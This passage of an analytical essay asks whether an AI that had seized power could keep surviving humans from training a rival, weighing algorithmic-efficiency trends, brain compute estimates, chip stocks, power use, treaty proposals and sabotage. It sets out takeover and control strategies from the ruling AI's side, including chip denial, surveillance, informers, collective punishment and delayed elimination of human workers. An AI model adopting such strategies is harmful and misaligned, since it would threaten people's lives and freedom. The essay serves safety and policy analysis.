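Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of text it is trained on, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's improvements have the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors, and estimated the factors that best fit the scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95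 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. But they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warn that they have no compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one, which is something like what survivors of a takeover might need to do. They also attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to bigger training runs rather than better algorithms.

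Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and puts the yearly gain at 4 to 8 times, with intervals as wide as 1 to 10. Barnett quotes a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and his best guess is now about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate covers all of training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, which his earlier study left out.

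He doesn't put much trust in any of these numbers. One common approach is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. So few models are suitable that the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The statistical approach he used in 2024 assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. He now calls that assumption clearly false, and the true rate could be much slower or faster than that approach suggested.

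A tenfold efficiency gain every year also looks strange over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Over ten more years, the same rate would reduce a training run of 10^27 FLOP to 10^17, which a single H100 could finish in about four minutes. Either the rate is too high or it can't last, and knowing where the past gains came from would help to tell which.

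### Whether small projects gain as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small language model of modern design, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same score. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten. According to other researchers' work, improvements they didn't test, such as better data, added less than another factor of ten. Together, these account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

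They then compared the LSTM and the Transformer at several sizes. The LSTM was the leading design for language models until about 2017, when the Transformer began to replace it, and nearly all large language models now use some form of Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, they estimated that the Transformer alone made training 352 times as efficient. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) multiplied that by another 3.7. With the smaller changes, the total gain came to about 3,360-fold. The two large changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

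This matters to a ruling AI because it is concerned with how much computing a rival needs to reach a fixed level of capability. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a brain-like kind of AI to replace language models, imagines that every lab adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its training runs. The measured advantage over an LSTM would keep growing for years, although nobody was discovering anything. None of that growth would reduce the computing needed to train a model that people already knew how to train with a Transformer. The minimum computing a rival needs falls only when somebody finds a further improvement, so a rate that partly reflects larger training runs exaggerates how fast it falls.

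The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from runs that a single H100 could finish in under an hour. They included no methods from after 2023 and did not cover training models to reason. The more optimistic estimates are not based on any test of whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, had too little data to check, so it assumes that gains are the same at every scale.

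A more recent experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 design and text to the 2025 versions of both gave a gain of about 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han think the true rate for large models is higher, partly because some improvements do nothing until a model is big. But they also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because a small model has little room for material it doesn't need.

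These estimates correspond to very different halving times:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Need halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho | All training, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Broad ability scores | 4× to 8× | 4 to 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | Extrapolation to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 11 months |
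| Patel and Han | Runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Under 100× over eleven years | under 1.5× | over 20 months |

Another check is the cost of matching an old model today. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 6 of this saving, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and fuller use of the chips for 2.5. On those figures, the cost excluding hardware improvements fell by a factor of 100 in seven years, or by half about every 13 months. However, GPT-2 was tiny by present standards, and no current model is old enough for a seven-year comparison.

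Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. But surviving humans could have far less computing than a ruling AI and still benefit from the Transformer. The small runs in the paper's comparison used around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, and an H100 does 10^16 FLOP in less than half a minute. People who kept ten H100s running for three months would have about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 2023 budget at which the extrapolation gives the full gain of 3,360.

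The compute a rival would need would depend on which people survived and what they knew. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach the same ability. In the same data, improvements shared across the field account for only a 7.5-fold gain, while the compute used for frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. A group that had lost access to the best lab's private methods might therefore need dozens of times as much compute as that lab's former employees would.

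### What one gaming GPU can run

Models that run on an ordinary computer are not far behind the best ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that costs less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

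People with more than one GPU could run more capable models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That figure covers models of any size, including some too large for a gaming card.

The lag in running models is short, but training one may still take far more compute than a gaming GPU can provide. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho describes, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT while using 3 percent of the compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Small models improve quickly partly because developers keep training bigger ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*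 concludes that developers' private know-how helps them more in compressing abilities into smaller models than in keeping a large lead at the frontier.

The price of running models shows the same pattern. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better methods, apart from cheaper hardware, cut the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this. If so, the fall would slow sharply once a ruling AI had closed the large data centers to people, because survivors could distill only from models they had already downloaded.

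### The brain as a reference point

The human brain gives a way to estimate the floor that doesn't depend on language models. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^15 FLOP per second. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells each second and multiplies by the number of FLOP each signal might be worth. Both inputs are very uncertain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an earlier essay by Byrnes, quotes Carlsmith's ranges as 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, so the answer could be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

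A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP by age 30, since 30 years is a little under a billion seconds. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 1,000 of them could do the same amount in a month. Doing it in a month would take 10 H100s at the low end of Carlsmith's range and 100,000 at the high end.

If the estimate is about right, human-level intelligence does not inherently require training runs as large as those AI companies now use. The human brain learns to do physics and run companies on perhaps a thousandth of 10^27 FLOP, and from far less text than a language model reads. A rival's builders would already know that such efficient learning is possible and would only have to work out how to do it.

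That may be extremely hard. Running a thousand H100s for a month won't produce an artificial scientist unless somebody knows what to run on them, and neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 FLOP don't include evolution's search for that design. Byrnes replies that the design has to fit into a small genome, so evolution can't have supplied much detail. But even a short design may take a long time to find.

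The comparison doesn't set a minimum either. Human brains use some of their computing for things like smell, and humans have hardly evolved since they began doing science. Paul Christiano points out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. He thinks an AI no smarter than a crow could conceivably outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them. On the other hand, a human-level AI running on a thousand chips would amount to one or a few scientists, and a rival would probably have to be much more than that to threaten a ruling AI.

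### Byrnes's case for a very low floor

Byrnes thinks that AI could match the brain's efficiency, and that the minimum computing a rival would need is already so low that controlling data centers would achieve little. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. The cortex, in his view, is a more or less uniform learning system that repeats the same basic unit about 100 million times, and it has invented farming, science and rockets with no change of design. He expects that somebody will eventually work out how it learns and will then be able to train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming GPU.

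His hardware estimate revises Carlsmith's figures downward, to between 10^13 and 10^14 signals per second in the brain and about 1 FLOP per signal. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 of an Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming GPU when he wrote. He considers even this very conservative, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip without imitating every cell, just as a program can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. He gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC of 2023 would be enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had known how to build such an AI for about three years.

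Training such an AI takes more computing than running it for a year. Byrnes reasons that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. He compares this with Karnofsky's figure for language models, which is several hundred million times. At human speed, one gaming GPU would need 20 years to simulate the equivalent of a 20-year childhood. Twenty GPUs might do it in a year if they could share the work. Byrnes suggests that writing the method directly for a chip might save a factor of 100, cutting one GPU's time to about ten weeks, but he admits that he offers no justification for that number.

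If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. A ruling AI that controlled every fab and data center would still have to find nearly every gaming computer on Earth.

The main evidence that scale will remain necessary is the history of AI research. Researchers have tried for decades to copy the brain's way of learning, with billions of dollars behind them, and Byrnes agrees that their simulations are still unimpressive toys. Language models have meanwhile become much more capable, mostly by using more compute and data. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a very long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. The comparison is limited, though, because suitcase makers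 were not spending billions looking for that idea.

Other estimates of the hardware needed are higher. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for running a human-level AI, which would take about 750 H100s at 40 percent use. Jacob Cannell, who also bases his estimates on the brain, told Byrnes that training would take more like 1,000 GPUs than one, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes later raised his estimate of what a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to as much as 100, after a reader reminded him of a man said to have memorized thousands of books. No gaming GPU has 100 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes stood by his overall conclusion.

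Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers may miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. This seems quite plausible, and is fairly close to what he thinks they are doing now. The minimum computing a rival needs would then stay high until somebody found the principle, after which it could drop by several orders of magnitude in a few years.

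Such a sudden drop would be harder for the ruling AI to manage than a steady decline, because the trend would give no warning. An AI that means to hold people down for as long as they exist would also have to consider advances that take a century or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if people got a human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes could find no written argument for that claim, and it is a guess about running such an AI, not training one.

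### Two illustrative cases

This example assumes, purely for illustration, that building a dangerous rival would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. One H100 at 40 percent use does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run would take around 320,000 H100s. The number needed ten years later depends heavily on how fast the computing requirement falls.

If the computing needed halves every 8 months, as in the 2024 estimate, it falls about 33,000-fold in ten years, to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, after 15 halvings. The 90-day run then takes only 10 H100s. If it halves every 24 months, which is nearer to the results at small scale, it falls only 32-fold, to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, after 5 halvings. The run then still takes 10,000 H100s, which would be far harder to power and hide than 10.

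If a person's brain uses 10^24 FLOP by age 30, the 10-chip group would train its model with about a thirtieth of that, and the 10,000-chip group with about thirty times as much as a person uses. In the faster case, then, engineers would have to train the model with considerably less computing than the middle estimate for the brain, and do so within a decade. That isn't impossible, since 3 × 10^22 FLOP is still within Carlsmith's range, but it is a good reason not to extend an 8-month halving time much further.

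A group with the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let people keep could complete the 90-day run after about nine and a half years of fast progress, or about 29 years of slow progress. If the run lasted a year instead, each date would come two halving periods sooner. If the starting requirement for a dangerous rival were 10^29 FLOP, it would still take 1,000 H100s after ten years of fast progress, or a million after ten years of slow progress.

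Both cases assume that methods keep improving after the takeover, when people would have few chips for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would hold back discovery as well as training, because an idea that matters at large scale can look unimportant, or even harmful, in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Byrnes expects the opposite for the kind of AI he has in mind, because he thinks progress toward it already comes from researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may have come to favor large scale because developers expected to have more compute every year. People who never expected to have more might look for different methods and find them. *Two AI Metrics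 Diverged* (2026) concludes that developers with small budgets keep catching up in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, but survivors who had to work in secret would share very little. Progress would probably be much slower than now, and it might come in jumps after long gaps, since a few rare design changes have produced most of the past gains. If the compute needed halved only once a decade, the 10-chip case would arrive after 150 years instead of ten, but a ruling AI that relied on withholding chips forever would still have to prepare for it.

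Saved weights might let people skip training altogether, since running a model takes so few GPUs. Byrnes expects the weights of any powerful AI to reach the dark web sooner or later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. A saved model wouldn't improve on its own, but its owners could let it reason for longer before each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as using ten times the compute in the first stage of training. The owners could also retrain a saved model for a new purpose with far less compute than it took to make. But saved weights get around the compute floor only if the best saved model can do AI research well enough to improve itself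 on a few GPUs. The ruling AI would then be in the 10-chip case from the first day, however slowly people's own methods improve. Otherwise, people would have a capable assistant but would still need the chips to train something better.

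## Whether factories, data centers, power and existing chips can be held

Whether a ruling AI could keep people below the compute floor depends on how many chips it takes to train a rival. In the two cases worked out above, a 90-day training run ten years after the takeover needs 10,000 H100s if methods improve slowly and only 10 if they improve fast. An AI that already controlled the world could probably stop any one group from getting 10,000 H100s. Making sure that no group anywhere has 10 is much harder, and controlling the factories and data centers helps only a little.

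### New chips

The supply of new AI chips is the easiest part to hold. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips in late 2025. Most AI chips came from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory, and ASML had no competitor in EUV lithography. China has its own smaller supply chain, which the AI would also have to take.

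People could not replace these plants quickly. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, even with its own engineers and usual suppliers. Survivors would first have to recreate the suppliers. Scher and colleagues think that if governments scrapped all AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They also expect any such attempt to be conspicuous, so a ruling AI would have years to notice it.

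Older factories are a weaker point. Scher and colleagues count a chip as advanced if it is made on a 28-nanometer or finer process, a standard the industry reached around 2011. They would restrict sales of such chips to countries outside the agreement they propose, including chips unrelated to AI. A top gaming card of 2015, built on a 28-nanometer process, does about 6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly a 160th of an H100's rated speed. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 1.6 million of these cards, which nobody could assemble unnoticed, but matching 10 would take only about 1,600, or somewhat more in practice because so many slow chips would lose time exchanging data.

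In the fast case, then, the AI would also have to hold or inspect many ordinary factories that make chips for things like cars. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. This would help less against people who had given up on AI chips and were using whatever chips they could get.

### Chips already sold

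Collecting the chips already in use would take far more work than stopping production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that customers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock had tripled in a year.

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that held through 2026, the year's sales would add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the world total to around 50 million. Shipments of Google's TPU accelerators alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. An AI that took over later would therefore have more chips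 to collect.

Most of these chips are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data centers by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies own another part. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not where they are, so these figures don't give the share outside large data centers, but that share is probably far below 29 percent.

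However, even a very small share of missed chips could be too much. The slow case needs 10,000 H100s, which is one part in 2,000 of the 2025 stock, so the AI could miss several thousand chips without leaving anybody enough for it. But ten H100s are only one part in two million. If the AI found 99.9 percent of the stock, the 20,000 chips it missed could equip 2,000 groups with ten chips each.

The count also leaves out gaming cards, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated accelerators. At the rated speed Byrnes used for the RTX 4090, about 120 of those cards would match 10 H100s. The gaming cards have much less memory and are harder to run as one machine. But manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and most of them go to private homes.

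The AI's position would improve over time, because existing chips would fail and people could not buy new ones. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Companies also retire working chips when newer ones do more computation with the same electricity, but survivors would keep theirs until they broke.

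Whether wear ends the threat depends on how fast chips fail compared with how fast methods improve. Suppose a group has 1,000 H100s, and half of those still working fail every five years. As in the earlier example, a 90-day run initially requires 320,000 H100s.

- If the computing needed halves every eight months, the group has enough after about six and a half years. Chips that never failed would have got it there only a year sooner.
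- If the need halves every two years, the group has enough after about 28 years, with around 20 chips left. Without wear it would have taken 17.
- If the need halves only once a decade, the chips fail faster than the need falls, and the group never catches up.

So unless human research had nearly stopped, a ruling AI could not just wait for the missing chips to fail. The five-year figure is a guess, and chips that people rarely switched on might last much longer.

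### Electricity

A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, according to Epoch AI, because the servers and cooling need electricity too. Each 700-watt H100 therefore requires about 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a similar figure, 1.5 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts each, ten H100s would draw about 14 kilowatts, and 10,000 about 14 megawatts.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that 1.9 gigawatts is about what 1.5 million American homes use. The last column below shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be for governments to find clusters of each size.

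| H100s | Power | Equivalent in US homes | Share of the 2025 stock | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 110,000 | 1 in 200 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 11,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,100 | 1 in 20,000 | Unclear |
| 10 | 14 kW | 11 | 1 in 2 million | Probably quite difficult |

An AI that ran the grid would have a good chance of noticing an unexplained load of 14 megawatts, and it could cut the power. A group that built its own power station would need a steady supply of fuel, and its chips would give off 14 megawatts of heat, since nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat.

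Fourteen kilowatts is about what two electric cars draw while charging at home. A farm generator or a modest solar array can supply it, so switching off the grid wouldn't stop a group with 10 chips. But the shutoff would cut power to water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals, and a great many people would die. For an AI that meant to keep people alive, the grid would be useful mainly for finding and disconnecting large electricity users.

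To also cut off small power sources, the AI would have to seize or monitor nearly every generator and solar panel in the world. It would then need the means to watch people as well as hold infrastructure.

### Export controls and nuclear safeguards

The American attempt to keep the best accelerators from China, which began in October 2022, is the nearest thing to a real test of chip denial. Chinese companies have still obtained computing power in several ways. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X, to comply with the rules, and Chinese companies bought them legally. Those companies can also rent computing abroad, and Huawei makes its own accelerators. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Nobody knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled in, and Epoch AI excludes them from its estimate of what Chinese companies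 own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security paper co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes a stricter system in which officials would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centers, check camera feeds that reveal tampering, and confirm that old chips had been destroyed. Software in the chips could measure signal delays to estimate their location, and lock them if they crossed a forbidden border.

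Hendrycks and colleagues argue that withholding compute works because compute largely determines what an AI can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its benchmark scores. This is good evidence that a group with little compute will fall behind its contemporaries, but not that it will stay harmless, because the compute needed for any given score keeps falling.

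Chip denial would probably be easier for a ruling AI than it has been for the United States. Much of the leakage came from trade. American companies wanted to keep selling to China, and the Chinese government wanted its companies to have the chips. Smugglers also depend on a supply of new accelerators, which would end when the AI took the factories. The AI would still have trouble tracing chips after their first sale. It could read every surviving sales record at once, but a chip may have changed hands several times without a record.

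Controls on nuclear weapons have a longer record. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

All four were governments with factories and territory of their own, and no private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb. This is encouraging for denial if building a rival AI takes 10,000 chips, because survivors would have no state behind them. It is much less encouraging if a rival takes only 10 chips, since no one has ever been able to build a bomb with so little equipment. The world has survived the treaty's four failures, but the ruling AI would need a better record because a single rival might be enough to overthrow it.

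### A ceiling that has to keep falling

Some people who want governments to halt AI have planned from the start for training to need less compute over time. In his 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also limit how much compute anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training became more efficient. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules.

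Such a ceiling might have to come down quickly. The MIRI draft treaty sets its limit at 16 unmonitored H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals have that many. But Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to drop below two H100s after two years, below one after three, and to a single RTX 4090 within five. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

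Their draft therefore aims to slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient training methods, ways of splitting a training run among many small sites, and better AI chips. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview these people, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

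A single discovery could still disrupt the plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer cut the computing needed about sevenfold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. After another advance of that size, 16 H100s would do the work of about 115, and inspectors might not learn of the advance until someone had used it.

The plan also depends on stopping before anyone has built a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say that if a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would be more invasive. A ruling AI would already be in that position, because at least one such model would exist and people might have copies of others.

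Retraining an old model is a particular problem. The draft limits it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at low numerical precision could do 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so they could reach the retraining limit in 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many would be public. Scher and colleagues think that stopping people from running these models is infeasible. A limit of 16 H100s may be reasonable while no saved model is dangerous, but a ruling AI that feared what people might do with saved weights would want a much lower limit.

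### Sabotage

The AI could still sabotage whatever people tried to do with chips it had failed to find. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rival states can already sabotage one another's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with a superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project first.

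Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks on AI projects and think defence is close to hopeless. The attacks start with spying and move on to secret sabotage, in which hackers or coerced insiders corrupt the data or degrade the training. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victims might blame bad luck. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centers. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

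Survivors with 10,000 chips would be in an even weaker position than a state. The AI would know how to break their software and wouldn't have to fear retaliation by a nuclear power. It would hardly need to escalate gradually, since it could destroy their site as soon as it found it.

Sabotage is much less useful against a group with 10 chips, because the AI has to know the project exists to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on satellite images to reveal undeclared data centers, but these would not show a few computers in an ordinary building. They don't expect the threat of sabotage to restrain terrorists or small rogue states, so they rely on withholding chips from those groups. For a more distant future in which AI needs less computing power, they suggest that trusted AI inspectors could examine the code running at each site. A ruling AI could do that too, but only at sites it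 knew about.

The ruling AI's own data centers would also be fragile, with the same exposed cooling systems and power lines, and people who couldn't build a rival AI might still be able to damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues count chip factories among the possible targets of sabotage as well. To hold these sites, the AI would have to defend them against whatever weapons people still had. In the first years, when it had few sites and perhaps depended on human staff to run them, one successful attack could set it back badly.

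### How a ruling AI differs from a government

Much of the draft treaty exists because governments don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. One of the two threats they single out is a secret state project, backed by an army and a national budget. After an AI takeover, there would be no independent states to run one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises another worry, that international restraint tends to concentrate power. That is a serious objection for people deciding whether to sign a treaty, but not for a ruling AI, which would already have all the power.

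The draft relies partly on whistleblowers, who would probably be scarcer after a takeover. But the AI could offer informers a comfortable life, or punish whole communities for keeping quiet. Some people would probably cooperate because they might fear a second superintelligence more than the first.

A ruling AI could also replace people's computers instead of only taking them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could withstand a capable state, and they hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips within another year or two. An AI that designed and made all the world's chips could build such locks into every new one. It could then trade people's old machines for phones and hospital computers locked against training a model. This would take longer than confiscation, but people would lose much less and have less reason to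 resist. The locks would have to keep working even as people learned more about them.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the AI could do the forbidden research itself. A government can't safely find out how little computing a superintelligence needs, because the discovery would create the danger it is trying to prevent. It has to watch the trend and hope there are no sudden jumps. The ruling AI could look for better methods on its own machines, keep them secret and work out which ones people were likely to find. It could then lower the computing ceiling before they did, so an advance like the Transformer would be less likely to surprise it.

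If a misaligned AI learned that a rival AI needs thousands of accelerators, however good the methods, it could hold the factories and large data centers and largely ignore the rest. But it might instead learn that Byrnes is right and one gaming computer is enough. It would then know from the start that holding the chip supply could only buy time.

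## How far ahead the AI is, and whether it still needs human workers

The ruling AI's reasons to kill or spare people would depend on how far ahead of them it was and whether it still needed their labor. While it needed people to run its fabs and power stations, killing everyone would destroy the industry that kept it running. Once machines could do that work, it would have most to fear from people if it was only slightly stronger than they were. With a vast lead, it might have little to fear from anything they built. The lead and the need for workers could change at different speeds, so an AI could be far better than people at science and still rely on them to replace a broken transformer.

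### While people run the fabs and the grid

AI Impacts argues in a blog post that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on knowledge that engineers carry in their heads and pass on through apprenticeship. Other companies have found this expertise hard to copy.

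*Extinction Attacks*, a blog essay on such attacks from the AI's point of view, estimates that the AI would have to take over power stations and grids within hours or days. It would then have a few years to restart the whole chip industry before much of its hardware failed. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, likewise lists the ability to carry on without people among four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind.

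A superintelligence might be able to work out how to do all these jobs by itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying them. Robots with excellent hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still lack these skills. If the AI practised beforehand, people would probably notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making chips than that it is lying about its goals. It could persuade or force the skilled workers to help, but it would need all the relevant ones to cooperate, and they are spread across many countries.

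These replies are much stronger if the AI attacks by surprise than if it already rules the world, because an AI in power could practise openly. It could have robots take over one machine at a time in a working fab, and keep the human engineers until the chips the robots made were good enough. Its need for human workers would therefore delay elimination, perhaps by decades, but not rule it out.

The same need for human workers would make it harder for the AI to deny people chips. To keep the fabs running, it would have to leave chip engineers and technicians at work within reach of accelerators. Some of these workers would be among the people best able to build a rival. They could steal chips, tamper with them or go on strike. The AI would have to guard them closely from the start, even if it could ignore almost everyone else.

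A misaligned AI that still needed human workers also wouldn't need all eight billion people. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs. Fifty million would be less than one percent of humanity. But those workers depend on many others for food and medicine, and they might not cooperate with an AI that had killed their families. Cotra thinks the number is worth tracking as it shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could manage with a small group who had joined it willingly or under threat.

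### How close machines are to replacing workers

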